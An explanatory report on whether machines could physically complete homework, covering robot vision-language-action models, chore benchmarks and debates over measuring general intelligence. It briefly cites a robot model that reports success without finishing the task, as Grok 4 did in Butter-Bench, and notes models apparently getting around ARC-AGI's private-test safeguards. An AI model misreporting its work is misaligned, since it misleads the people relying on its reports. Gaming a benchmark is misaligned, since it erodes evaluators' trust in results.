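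This progress depends on the set-up more than the percentages suggest. Four of those five stronger models also took Huang and colleagues' bowl-stacking test, and all four scored zero, mainly because they ran out of steps after repeatedly failing to grip the rim. The two tests used different robots, controls and action limits, and one was simulated, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Checking also can't undo some mistakes, such as when Opus 5.5 squeezed the curved lid of a pen, which shot out of the robot's reach.

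Models still lose track of where the robot is. Berman and colleagues asked models to walk a real robot dog once around an office corridor using only its camera, and every model failed. Some walked past the turn, while others turned too far or not far enough and ended up going back the way they had come. In simulated navigation, where a separate program handled the walking, Mythos Preview had the best score, 54 out of 100. Every model tested did better when told which direction the robot was facing.

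Practice helped on a short route but not on a long one. In one of these tests, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all its commands before the robot moved. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer and harder course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The arms in Leet and colleagues' experiment stay in one place, so their results don't show whether models from later in 2026 could guide a robot around the office.

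The newer tests concentrate on how well models move robots and objects rather than on social cues, and no one seems to have repeated Butter-Bench's two social subtasks with a 2026 model. The homework job could need both social skills in its last minute. If the teacher isn't at the desk at 8:30, a robot that puts the page down, reports success and leaves has made the same mistake Grok 4 made with the butter.

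## How well do robots handle everyday tasks in places they have not seen?

To do homework at an unfamiliar desk, a robot has to open a drawer, take one sheet from a stack and pick up a pen, without having practised on that drawer or pen. The robots that come closest to doing such chores mostly run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

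### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers usually start from a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, built its model π0.7 on Gemma3, an open Google language model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a second network of 860 million parameters generates the robot's movements.

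The next step is learning from demonstration, using camera images and movements recorded while a person operates the robot. According to the roboticist Benjie Holson in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the operator usually either moves one copy of the robot by hand while a second copy matches it, or wears a virtual-reality headset. The operator repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. Training then adjusts the network until its output for a given set of images resembles what the operator did.

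The network may learn changes in position instead of positions. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, describe a household robot, in simulation, whose model also predicts future camera images. For most of the robot's joints, the model learns

b = u − x

where u is the position that the operator commanded and x is the joint's position when the current stretch of movement began. If the elbow starts at 40 degrees and the operator sends it to 43, the model learns "+3".

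The model outputs a short sequence of movements at a time. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) predicts 50 commands, each with 23 numbers for the robot's base, torso, arms and grippers. The robot carries out at most 32 of the commands, discards the rest, then takes new pictures and predicts another 50. If a sheet of paper slides while the arm is moving, the robot normally continues with movements based on the old pictures until the next prediction, which can take the slide into account. In He and colleagues' system, one sequence covers about two seconds.

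New pictures don't always show what to do next. A closed drawer looks the same before the robot has taken out the paper as it does afterwards. He and colleagues therefore gave their model images from the previous two seconds and trained a separate network to estimate how far the task had progressed. They divided each task into K stages of equal length, with

K = ⌈T/30⌉, but at least 5 and at most 15

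where T is the average time in seconds that a human operator needs, and the brackets mean rounding up. A task that takes an operator 352 seconds, about the average for the 100 tasks they trained on, has 12 stages.

The first round of training, on text and images, gives the model knowledge about objects. Holson told Scientific American that a model already has some idea of what a teapot is, and that people fill teapots with water, before it sees a demonstration. This material doesn't teach the model how to move. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) argues that nobody posts instructions on how to move your arm while cleaning a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and can't easily put it into words.

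The company tested how much this matters by further training an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots, on demonstrations of a set of household tasks. The model succeeded at none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average. The company's own π0.6, which had also learned from a large collection of robot data, averaged 52% success and 72% progress after the same kind of further training. The comparison shows that the robot data was essential, but not how much the text and images contributed, because both models had learned from them.

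### Holson's 15 chores

Those household tasks came from a challenge that Holson published in September 2025. Holson, who works at Robust AI, was disappointed by a robot sports competition because he thought people would rather have robots that did their chores. He filmed himself doing 15 tasks, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. To win a medal, a robot had to do the task autonomously and take no more than ten times as long as Holson, and the video had to be unedited and at normal speed.

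He chose tasks that he thought the usual methods couldn't manage. Robots that learned from demonstration could fold towels, but they had no sense of touch, could do little with their hands besides open and close them, and were accurate to perhaps 1 to 3 cm. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had expected robots to complete the first bronze tasks within a month or two and the hardest tasks in a year to a year and a half.

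In December 2025, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done most of the challenge's tasks. The table shows which tasks had been done when Holson published a second round. "Done" means one of Physical Intelligence's robots did the task.

| Category | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: done |
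| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done, with an easier start |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-poop bag: done | Peel an orange: done only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

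Scientific American gives the company's total as 11 of the 15. That number seems to include the orange, which Physical Intelligence didn't count because the rules forbade tools. The key is also a partial result, because Holson wanted someone to drop a ring of keys into the robot's hand, and the company's robot picked the key up from a table. An unclaimed task isn't necessarily too hard. Nobody had claimed the self-closing push door, even though a robot had already got through the pull door, which Holson considered harder.

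The company hadn't treated the challenge as a major research project. Most of the work was collecting demonstrations, and most tasks had less than nine hours of data. The company also admitted that its robots were often inconsistent. With a 52% success rate, they failed a typical task about half the time, which is too unreliable for running a household even though it was enough to win a medal.

Holson had expected spreading peanut butter and turning a key to require force sensors, but the robots had none. They had cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. When a robot presses a knife onto bread, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the network can learn from those images how hard to press. In a passage quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson says he was also wrong to think that some of the tasks needed hands with many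 fingers, since simple pincer grippers were enough.

He was much less impressed by how general the robots were. He told Scientific American that a robot might fail if given a different table, different lighting and a different sock. Each step towards generality seemed to need about ten times as much data. If nine hours of demonstrations are enough for one sock on one table, the first step would take 90 hours and the second 900, or about 112 eight-hour days. The tenfold figure is one experienced roboticist's rule of thumb, not a measured law, but it suggests why a video can appear years before a product.

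The results still shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He expects most of that time to go into making them reliable and safe, and points out that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

### New homes and new appliances

Testing a robot in an unfamiliar home shows whether its skills carry over to places it was not trained in. Physical Intelligence acknowledged that developers had mostly tested robot models in places that closely matched their training data. In April 2025 it introduced π0.5, which could attempt to clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, though the company described it as far from perfect. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a second-hand summary, puts its success rate at roughly 50% to 80%, depending on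 the task, and reports that the company wanted 98% to 99% before selling to consumers. Even at 98%, a robot that did ten chores a day would fail at about one every five days.

A year later, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) described asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. With only that instruction, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several rounds of coaching, the company trained another model to give the instructions, and the robot could then work without the person.

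Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports a success rate of 5% without guidance and 95% with it. This suggests that the robot could already make most of the necessary movements but couldn't work out which ones to make, or in what order. The article adds that the model couldn't carry out a long sequence from one general command, such as making toast from start to finish. A command to complete a homework assignment would also require a long sequence of steps.

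The air fryer wasn't entirely new to the model either. The company searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and some related material in a public dataset. None of it looked much like the test, so the model had apparently combined several things it had learned. But the training data is so large that even the company has trouble telling whether a task is unfamiliar to the model.

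In another test, π0.7 folded laundry using a pair of heavy industrial arms, though all its laundry data came from a much smaller robot. Its success rate matched that of people controlling the large arms remotely for the first time. These operators had folded laundry with the smaller robot and had an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience. This is good evidence that a skill can carry over from one robot to another, but the robot stayed in one place and the company ran the test itself.

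Customers still train Physical Intelligence's models for their own jobs. The company opened its models to outside developers in October 2026 and told them, in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), to upload data from their robots and fine-tune a model on it, meaning train it further. A homework robot built this way would probably need its own recordings of paper, pens and desks.

### The BEHAVIOR challenge

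Outside tests make it easier to compare systems from different teams. One of the largest is the BEHAVIOR challenge, which Stanford launched in 2025. Teams control a simulated robot that has to move between rooms, use both arms and finish whole chores, such as tidying a bedroom or washing dog toys. For 2026, Stanford doubled the chores to 100 and increased the simulated homes from three to seven. It supplied 200 demonstrations of each chore by human operators, totalling 1,950 hours.

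Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks teams by Q-score, which gives partial credit. A chore's goal is a list of conditions, and some goals can be met in more than one way. For each way c, the score is the share of conditions that the robot has satisfied, and the best one counts:

Q = max over c of (conditions satisfied in c ÷ all conditions in c)

Suppose the robot has to put two notebooks and a pen in a drawer and close it. If it puts all three items in but leaves the drawer open, it meets three of the four conditions and scores 0.75, but it hasn't completed the chore. If the goal allows either of two drawers, the score is based on the one for which the robot met more conditions.

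| System | Test | Q-score | Chores fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 winner | 50 chores, private test | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| He and colleagues, 2026 second place | 100 chores, private test | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | 100 chores, public test, self-reported | 0.641 | 45.4% |
| SenseNova's system using GPT-6 Astra | 100 chores, one try each, self-reported | not given | 37% |

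The second-place entry in 2026 had more than three times the full-completion rate of Robot Learning Collective's winning entry a year earlier. The chores differed between the two years, but the 2026 time limit was stricter, at one and a half times the average human time instead of twice. The 2026 winner must have had a Q-score of at least 0.615. The 45.4% and 41.2% aren't directly comparable, because teams can use the public test while still adjusting their systems.

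Robots also got further on the chores they didn't finish. If a completed chore earns 1, the average credit on the others is

(Q − S) / (1 − S)

where S is the share fully completed. That gives about 0.16 for the 2025 winner and 0.35 for He and colleagues. In other words, a robot that failed a chore in 2026 had still satisfied about a third of the conditions, which might leave the sheet of paper on the floor beside an open drawer.

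In the fourth system in the table, a general language model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled the robot, an approach discussed in the previous section. The system's developers gave the model notes prepared from the demonstrations. According to He and colleagues, preparing and running each chore took more than 70 million tokens (the pieces of text and images that the model processes) and over 400 minutes on average. The system succeeded at 37 of 100 chores with one try at each, so chance could easily have made the total 30 or 45. Still, the result is close to that of a specially trained robot model, though it took far more resources.

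The top systems rely a good deal on specialisation. For example, He and colleagues trained separate additions to their model for groups of similar chores, and others for picking up, placing, opening and closing. The 2025 winner had a rule that applied only to chores with a radio. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that a single model for 50 of the 2026 chores scored 0.452, while models specialised for particular chores scored 0.576. The rules allow this, and every team had 200 demonstrations of each chore in the test. The challenge therefore measures how well a robot can finish long chores it has practised, not how it would do with an unfamiliar chore in an unfamiliar house.

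Robots can succeed almost every time on a small, fixed set of tasks. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports a 99.3% success rate in the RoboEval Challenge, on 1,000 unpublished starting set-ups per task, and the third-placed team reached 98.9%. Larchenko had also worked on the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner, which completed 12.4% of its chores. That gap is due much more to differences between the tests than to the engineer.

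### Tests on real robots

A simulated house leaves out some of the friction, glare and wear of a real one. RoboArena compares robot models in the real world, using testers at many sites. Each tester runs two models without knowing which is which and says which did better, and the organisers use these judgments to rank the models. Blind paired comparisons make favouritism difficult and let one test cover very different places. But the ranking doesn't show how often the models succeed, since even the top one could fail most of the time.

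RoboDojo, a later benchmark, tests models in simulation and on real robots. According to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, GPT-6 Astra ranked above the 40 publicly available robot models in a comparison on 42 tasks, though precise and fast movements remained difficult for it.

The same paper tested its own model on real robots, with 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings and 20 trials of each. The model averaged 57.9% success, failing about two times in five, compared with 26.7% success for π0.5. Developers have an incentive to get the best results from their own system, so an independent test might show a smaller gap.

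Its most relevant experiment for the homework question tested how a robot recovers from mistakes. The robot made pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes, and sometimes failed while handling the paper filter. When it tried again without any changes, it completed one filter step in 14 of 100 trials and the other in 8. The researchers then added a small network that used the record of the failed attempt to change the next one, and the robot succeeded in 94 and 82 of 100 trials. As with the software agents discussed earlier, a second try helps little if the machine repeats its first mistake.

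### How to read a robot video

Most people see home robots in short videos, which can be genuine and still mislead. In late 2025, for example, Memo, a wheeled, two-armed home robot from Sunday Robotics, made espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. According to TechSpot, it filled the coffee holder, pressed down the grounds, locked the holder into the machine, placed a cup, started the machine and delivered the drink.

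A viewer needs to know who was controlling the robot. Sunday trains Memo on data from people who do chores in $400 sensor gloves, so human movements shaped what Memo does even if nobody was steering it that day. Other companies use people during the work itself. 1X sells a home robot with remote human assistance, according to TechSpot, and a business that uses Physical Intelligence's models refers to its "remote intervention team". The 100-metre race at the World Humanoid Robot Games became fully autonomous only in 2026, according to the Beijing government (2026).

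The number of attempts matters as much. If a robot succeeds with probability p and the company films n independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one good video is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that succeeds 52% of the time, which was Physical Intelligence's average in Holson's challenge, has an 89% chance of producing at least one good video in three attempts. A robot that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance in 20 attempts. One cup of espresso from Memo therefore shows that the robot can make espresso, but not how often it would succeed.

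Many videos also run faster than real time. One in Physical Intelligence's October 2026 announcement is labeled "2x speed", which lets viewers work out the true duration. Holson originally insisted on normal speed. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he dropped the rule for the second round, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to follow it. Speed matters more for a page of homework due at 8:30 than for making an espresso.

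The room may be the hardest thing to judge from a video, because someone may have cleared the counter, put the cup in its usual place and chosen a machine that the robot had practised on. A running track is an extreme case of a prepared setting. In August 2026, two humanoid robots ran 100 metres in less time than Usain Bolt's world record and then crashed into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*.

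Alper Canberk, Sunday's head of research on robot learning, told WFTV that many robots look capable in places they have seen before but struggle in a new home. Existing models can also lose track of objects and rooms that are out of view. Sunday gives its robot a 3D map of the home to consult while it works. The company trained its model on scans of more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data. Canberk says the robot then handled tasks that combine moving and carrying more coherently in homes it hadn't seen, but he gave no success rate. For a fair test, we would need to know whether a person had scanned the home beforehand, as Google mapped roads for its driverless car.

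Finally, viewers should look at the result as well as the movements. Several readers complained to Holson that robots in the cleaning videos waved a sponge around without getting much clean, so his second round includes a large ketchup spill that the robot must clean off the counter completely. For homework, the equivalent would be a close-up of the finished page.

### Paper, pen and page

Fetching paper is the part of the desk work that robots are closest to doing. π0.7's training data includes opening drawers, the BEHAVIOR robots move objects between rooms, and *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) includes stacking notebooks in its test set. A single sheet is harder to pick up than a notebook because it sticks to the sheet below and bends when the gripper pushes it. The dog-poop bag may be a better comparison, because Physical Intelligence's robot had to separate two thin layers of plastic.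 It succeeded, though the company called this extremely hard.

Partial credit can overstate a robot's usefulness here too. In one task in *RoboQuest* (2026), a robot searches a room for objects. It gets a third of the credit for an object when it opens the right compartment, two thirds when it takes the object out, and all of it when the object stands on a tray. It keeps the two thirds even if it then drops the object. By the same rule, a homework robot that took out its only clean sheet of paper and dropped it out of reach would score 67%, even though it could no longer do the homework.

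Writing with a pen resembles spreading peanut butter with a knife, since the robot has to pick up a thin tool, grip it firmly and press it against a surface. Writing leaves far less room for error, though. An error of 1 cm doesn't matter on a sandwich but would put a 3 mm letter on the wrong line. Bread also squashes visibly under the knife, whereas paper on a hard desk hardly moves, so it's harder to judge the pressure from camera images. The robot can also go back over a spot it missed with the peanut butter, but a second try with a pen leaves a second line.

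When Physical Intelligence published its results on Holson's tasks, it said that language models could solve olympiad problems but "can't write down the answer with a pencil". Earlier sections described robots that write with pens by other methods, but no published demonstration seems to show a vision-language-action model filling a page of lined paper. The company needed less than nine hours of data for most of Holson's tasks, so someone could try training a model to do this.

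In the test of this kind closest to handwriting, from *Entangle* (2026), a real robot has to trace the letters C, V, P and R with a computer mouse and press its button five times. Each trial starts at 100 points and loses 10 for every letter that is missing or unreadable. A robot could therefore score 60 with all four letters unreadable if it did everything else correctly.

A robot would have to turn pages if the assignment was in a textbook. In his second round, Holson asks for a robot to turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, which means separating thin pages and reading the numbers on them. He had never seen a robot do this, and no successful entry seems to have appeared. He guessed it might not be especially difficult, but said he was less confident in his guesses than he used to be.

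## What would success or failure say about general competence?

If the ninth-grader's teacher accepted a page that a machine produced from start to finish, two people could agree on every detail of how it happened and still disagree about whether the machine had shown general competence. They might disagree about whether using a pen is related to intelligence, whether a skill counts if the builders planned for it, and whether a teacher's mistake is evidence about the machine.

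### Beavers, pens and Moravec's paradox

Some researchers think physical skill is part of intelligence, or even its foundation. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) take this view in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, whose 27 authors include the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They point out that programs could already beat anyone at chess, but engineers had yet to build an effective system that could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set and put out the pieces. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam, as a robot or in a simulation.

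The chess example illustrates Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Things that people find hard, such as chess and algebra, are often easier to automate than things they find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup. The algebra is probably the easiest part of the homework job for AI, even though it takes the student real effort. Robots still find it difficult to take one sheet from a stack, which the student does without thinking.

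Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. In a passage that Zador and colleagues quote, he calls abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", which works only because much older, mostly unconscious skills support it. Animals have been evolving those skills for more than 500 million years, and picking up a cup seems easy only because we inherited them. Zador and colleagues infer that matching animals' perception and movement would be most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller.

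A rival explanation is that robots lack training data because, as Physical Intelligence argued, people rarely write down how they move. If that is the whole problem, robots should improve steadily as companies record more movement, but the gains may shrink if robots also need something like the structure that evolution built into nervous systems.

The evidence is mixed. When Physical Intelligence compared two models on household tasks, only the one trained on earlier robot data completed any, which supports the data explanation. But Holson's rule of thumb that each step towards generality takes ten times as much data suggests that recordings are an inefficient substitute for something else. Both explanations could be right, since one covers why people find movement easy and the other why machines find it hard.

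Handwriting doesn't fit Moravec's paradox neatly. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, and children take years to learn how, yet a cheap plotter can do it. The plotter lacks older abilities, such as finding the paper and feeling whether the pen is touching it.

The best reply to Zador and colleagues is that AI developed language skills before physical ones. In 2022, they wrote that language models still struggled with physical common sense because the models weren't grounded in real-world experience. By 2026, general language models could direct robot arms, although clumsily. Physical skill may still be part of intelligence, but it's now harder to argue that it has to come first.

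In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Bing Brunton argues more cautiously that a body may be necessary for developing intelligence, because the only systems people agree are intelligent are some humans and animals, which all have bodies. But they are also all alive and products of evolution, so these examples can't show which shared feature matters. Brunton's claim that a well-designed body makes control simpler is easier to confirm. For example, a spring in a plotter's pen holder adjusts when the paper bulges, so the software doesn't have to work out how far to lower the pen.

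### Intelligence without hands

A paralysed student who dictates the answers to an algebra worksheet is no less intelligent than a classmate who writes them down. On this view, general intelligence is cognitive, and getting a machine to hold a pen is a separate engineering problem. Turing similarly didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that a pupil who lacks some senses can still be educated if teacher and pupil can communicate.

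Some current tests of general intelligence also leave out physical skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of small computer games designed to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes. Nothing moves until the player acts, and a game has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on one square. A system that had never touched an object could get a perfect score. However, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Read literally, that definition includes writing with a pen, which the games don't test.

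Keller's case supports the cognitive view less than it first appears to, because she learned her first words by touch, as her teacher spelled them into her hand. A paralysed student has usually also spent years seeing, hearing and feeling the world. These examples show that people can be intelligent without certain senses or movements, but not that anyone could become intelligent without any contact with the physical world.

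The stronger objection is that physical tasks also test memory, perception and planning. In Butter-Bench, people did far better than any language model at steering the same robot, so the robot's body can't explain the gap. A paralysed student could tell a helper where the paper is, which pen to use and when the ink has skipped. A model that couldn't give those directions would still fail the assignment if it had robot hands.

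If a model controlling a robot fails at a homework assignment, a person could try the same assignment by remote control, with only the robot's camera and the model's set of commands. If the person succeeds, the model's perception or planning was probably at fault. If the person also fails, the model's failure is weak evidence about its intelligence.

### A skill or the ability to learn one

Once people know what a test involves, someone can build a device just to pass it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge, which he calls priors, or by giving a system a lot of practice, which he calls experience. With unlimited amounts of either, a system can excel at one task and be unable to do anything else.

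Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond them. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. He called skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence".

By this definition, the homework machine that satisfied Devadath's lab teacher had almost no intelligence. It had the text, the layout rules and the letter shapes before it started. When the teacher caught the first version, Devadath, not the machine, learned from the mistake and wrote a better program. To forge another student's work, he would have had to record a new set of letters.

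HandwritingAgent does better by Chollet's standard because it can work from a few samples by a writer it hasn't encountered. But its builders designed the procedure specifically for handwriting, so they deserve some of the credit for its flexibility.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to it. An old mathematician who learns new subjects slowly but can draw on fifty years of knowledge would still seem intelligent to most people.

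Measuring the ability to learn is also difficult. The ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of Chollet's definition, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. A test also becomes less novel over time. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks used unique puzzles and kept the official test set private, but the ARC Prize Foundation believes developers' models got around these safeguards, whether or not the developers intended it. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning.

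The foundation cites as evidence a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. Developers could train models on algebra homework in the same way, since a program can easily generate worksheets and check the answers.

ARC-AGI-3's designers tested whether two games were different by asking whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. Suppose each game takes a 100-line program. If a single 90-line program solves both, the games are probably too similar. By this standard, a second student isn't a new task for Devadath's machine, because the same program would work with different recordings. A biology worksheet that asks for a labelled drawing of a cell might be a new task.

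### What a fooled judge shows

A forged page can pass because it is good or because the teacher isn't looking carefully. Critics have raised the same problem with Turing's test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) explains that some people think the test is too easy because judges make mistakes. Others think it is too hard because the machine has to deceive the judge, while a human only has to be honest. Around 1980, the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could pass by imitating the surface of conversation.

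Language models have passed several versions of the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen told some models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the person, so 50% means they couldn't tell the difference.

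| Machine | Undergraduate judges | Online judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 27.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26.4% | 47.1% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18.3% | 27.4% |

Every machine in the table did better against the online judges than against the undergraduates. Llama with the persona seemed more human than the real people to the online judges, but not to the undergraduates. The judges' reasons also had little to do with intelligence in the usual sense, since they mentioned linguistic style most often and knowledge or reasoning much less.

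Longer conversations didn't clearly help interrogators tell the AI from the person. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to 15 minutes, interrogators picked out the real person in only 41% of games against GPT-5 with a persona and 44% against Llama with one. But in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit and found that only one of 37 interrogators got it wrong. They concluded that claims of passing were premature, but they had tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. The two studies differed in their models, instructions and judges, so the time limit may not explain the different results.

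A test in Finland shows more directly how judges can mislead themselves. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has less training data than English and a large gap between formal and everyday language. In 36 games, 17 judges made the right final choice, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. In the 23 exchanges where they relied on it, they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times, usually because the colloquial answer came from the model.

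Teachers who treat mistakes as a sign of a real student could be fooled in the same way. A forger who knew what the teacher considered typical of students could imitate it, and the teacher's experience would make the forgery more convincing.

The Finnish result also shows the danger of counting any failure to spot the machine as a pass. Segersven and Henttonen scored the judges by subtracting wrong choices from right ones and dividing by the number of games:

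(17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03

A score of 0 means the judges were guessing, and 1 means every judge was right. With only 36 games, the 95% range runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges who made a choice would have been right about two times in three. So the model may have been quite easy to recognise, but the test was too small to show it.

Such tests are still useful even though the judges influence the results. GPT-4.5 with the persona fooled the same groups of judges far more often than ELIZA did, and that difference must come from the machines and their instructions. Segersven and Henttonen also think the objection about surface imitation underestimates how much a speaker must know to pass as a member of a community. In an earlier test with rock climbers, a language model could use the slang and state the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. A teacher who knows the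 ninth-grader well might notice a similar gap.

It is less clear how much credit a model deserves for passing, because researchers wrote the persona instructions that roughly doubled GPT-4.5's results. Segersven and Henttonen tried to reduce this help by asking a model to write its own instructions, but they still told it how long each answer should be, based on the length of the human's.

### Astra's two scores

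OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model each new situation, carries out the action the model chooses, and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

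The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. For each level, the basic score is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a typical successful human player needed and a is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

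With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. OpenAI's harness also preserved its private reasoning between moves and used compaction, which condenses older material when the record gets too long. Memory mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 percentage points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

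OpenAI had complained about the harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. Without these settings, the model had to work out the game again after every move and eventually lost the record of its earliest moves. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair.

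Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so letting a model do the same tests it more like a person. But if every company uses its own software, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better harness. News outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage did too. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them.

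The ARC Prize Foundation is much more suspicious of help designed for a particular test. One harness, built by researchers who had worked with three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it wants to measure the AI's intelligence rather than how cleverly people prepared it for one benchmark.

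The same dispute arises over whether to count Devadath, who built the homework plotter, as part of the system. The system is very capable if it includes him, a resourceful student, but otherwise it is a printer that varies his recorded letters. Both disputes are about how much of a success to credit to the machine and how much to whoever prepared it, and measuring the result more accurately won't settle them.

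Success is better evidence of general competence if the preparation would also be useful for other jobs. Astra's memory features would help with almost any long task, and an ordinary plotter can draw any path. Recordings of one student's letters are useful only for imitating that student. A hired courier would be useful for other jobs too, but the courier does part of this one for the AI. Like ARC Prize, a homework test could publish separate results for the system with only general-purpose equipment and with everything its builders added.

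OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. In OpenAI's set-up, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks, and Astra was much less reliable at handling objects in Huang and colleagues' robot tests.

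### A homework test that would tell us more

In a more informative test, the builders would first hand over a finished system and list the people, tools and earlier engineering that count as part of it. They could change nothing afterwards. The organisers would choose the students, worksheets and rooms only after the handover.

An *unseen student* rules out a machine that replays recordings of one person's writing. The system would have to work out the student's handwriting and typical mistakes from three old pages, as in the ninth-grader's case. An *unseen subject* rules out a solver and page layout designed for algebra. One assignment might ask for a map with a key, and another for a paragraph about a poem. An *unseen room* rules out a desk with the paper already clamped in place. The system would have to find the paper and cope with the lighting and the available pen.

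The builders also couldn't do *task-specific preparation*, such as training on thousands of imitation homework pages or writing a harness with instructions for forging them. Otherwise, the system might succeed mainly because people had anticipated the test. This condition would be the hardest to enforce, because ordinary training data already contains a lot of homework. The organisers could at least keep the details secret until the builders hand over the system, and use new kinds of assignments each time.

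*Blind judges* don't know where a page came from, so that knowledge can't affect their decisions. The judges should be the students' own teachers, since strangers couldn't tell whether the writing was typical of the student. Teachers who knew that a particular pile contained forgeries would look at it much more suspiciously than usual, so they could instead agree at the start of the year to take part in an unspecified study, with the consent of the school, the students and their parents.

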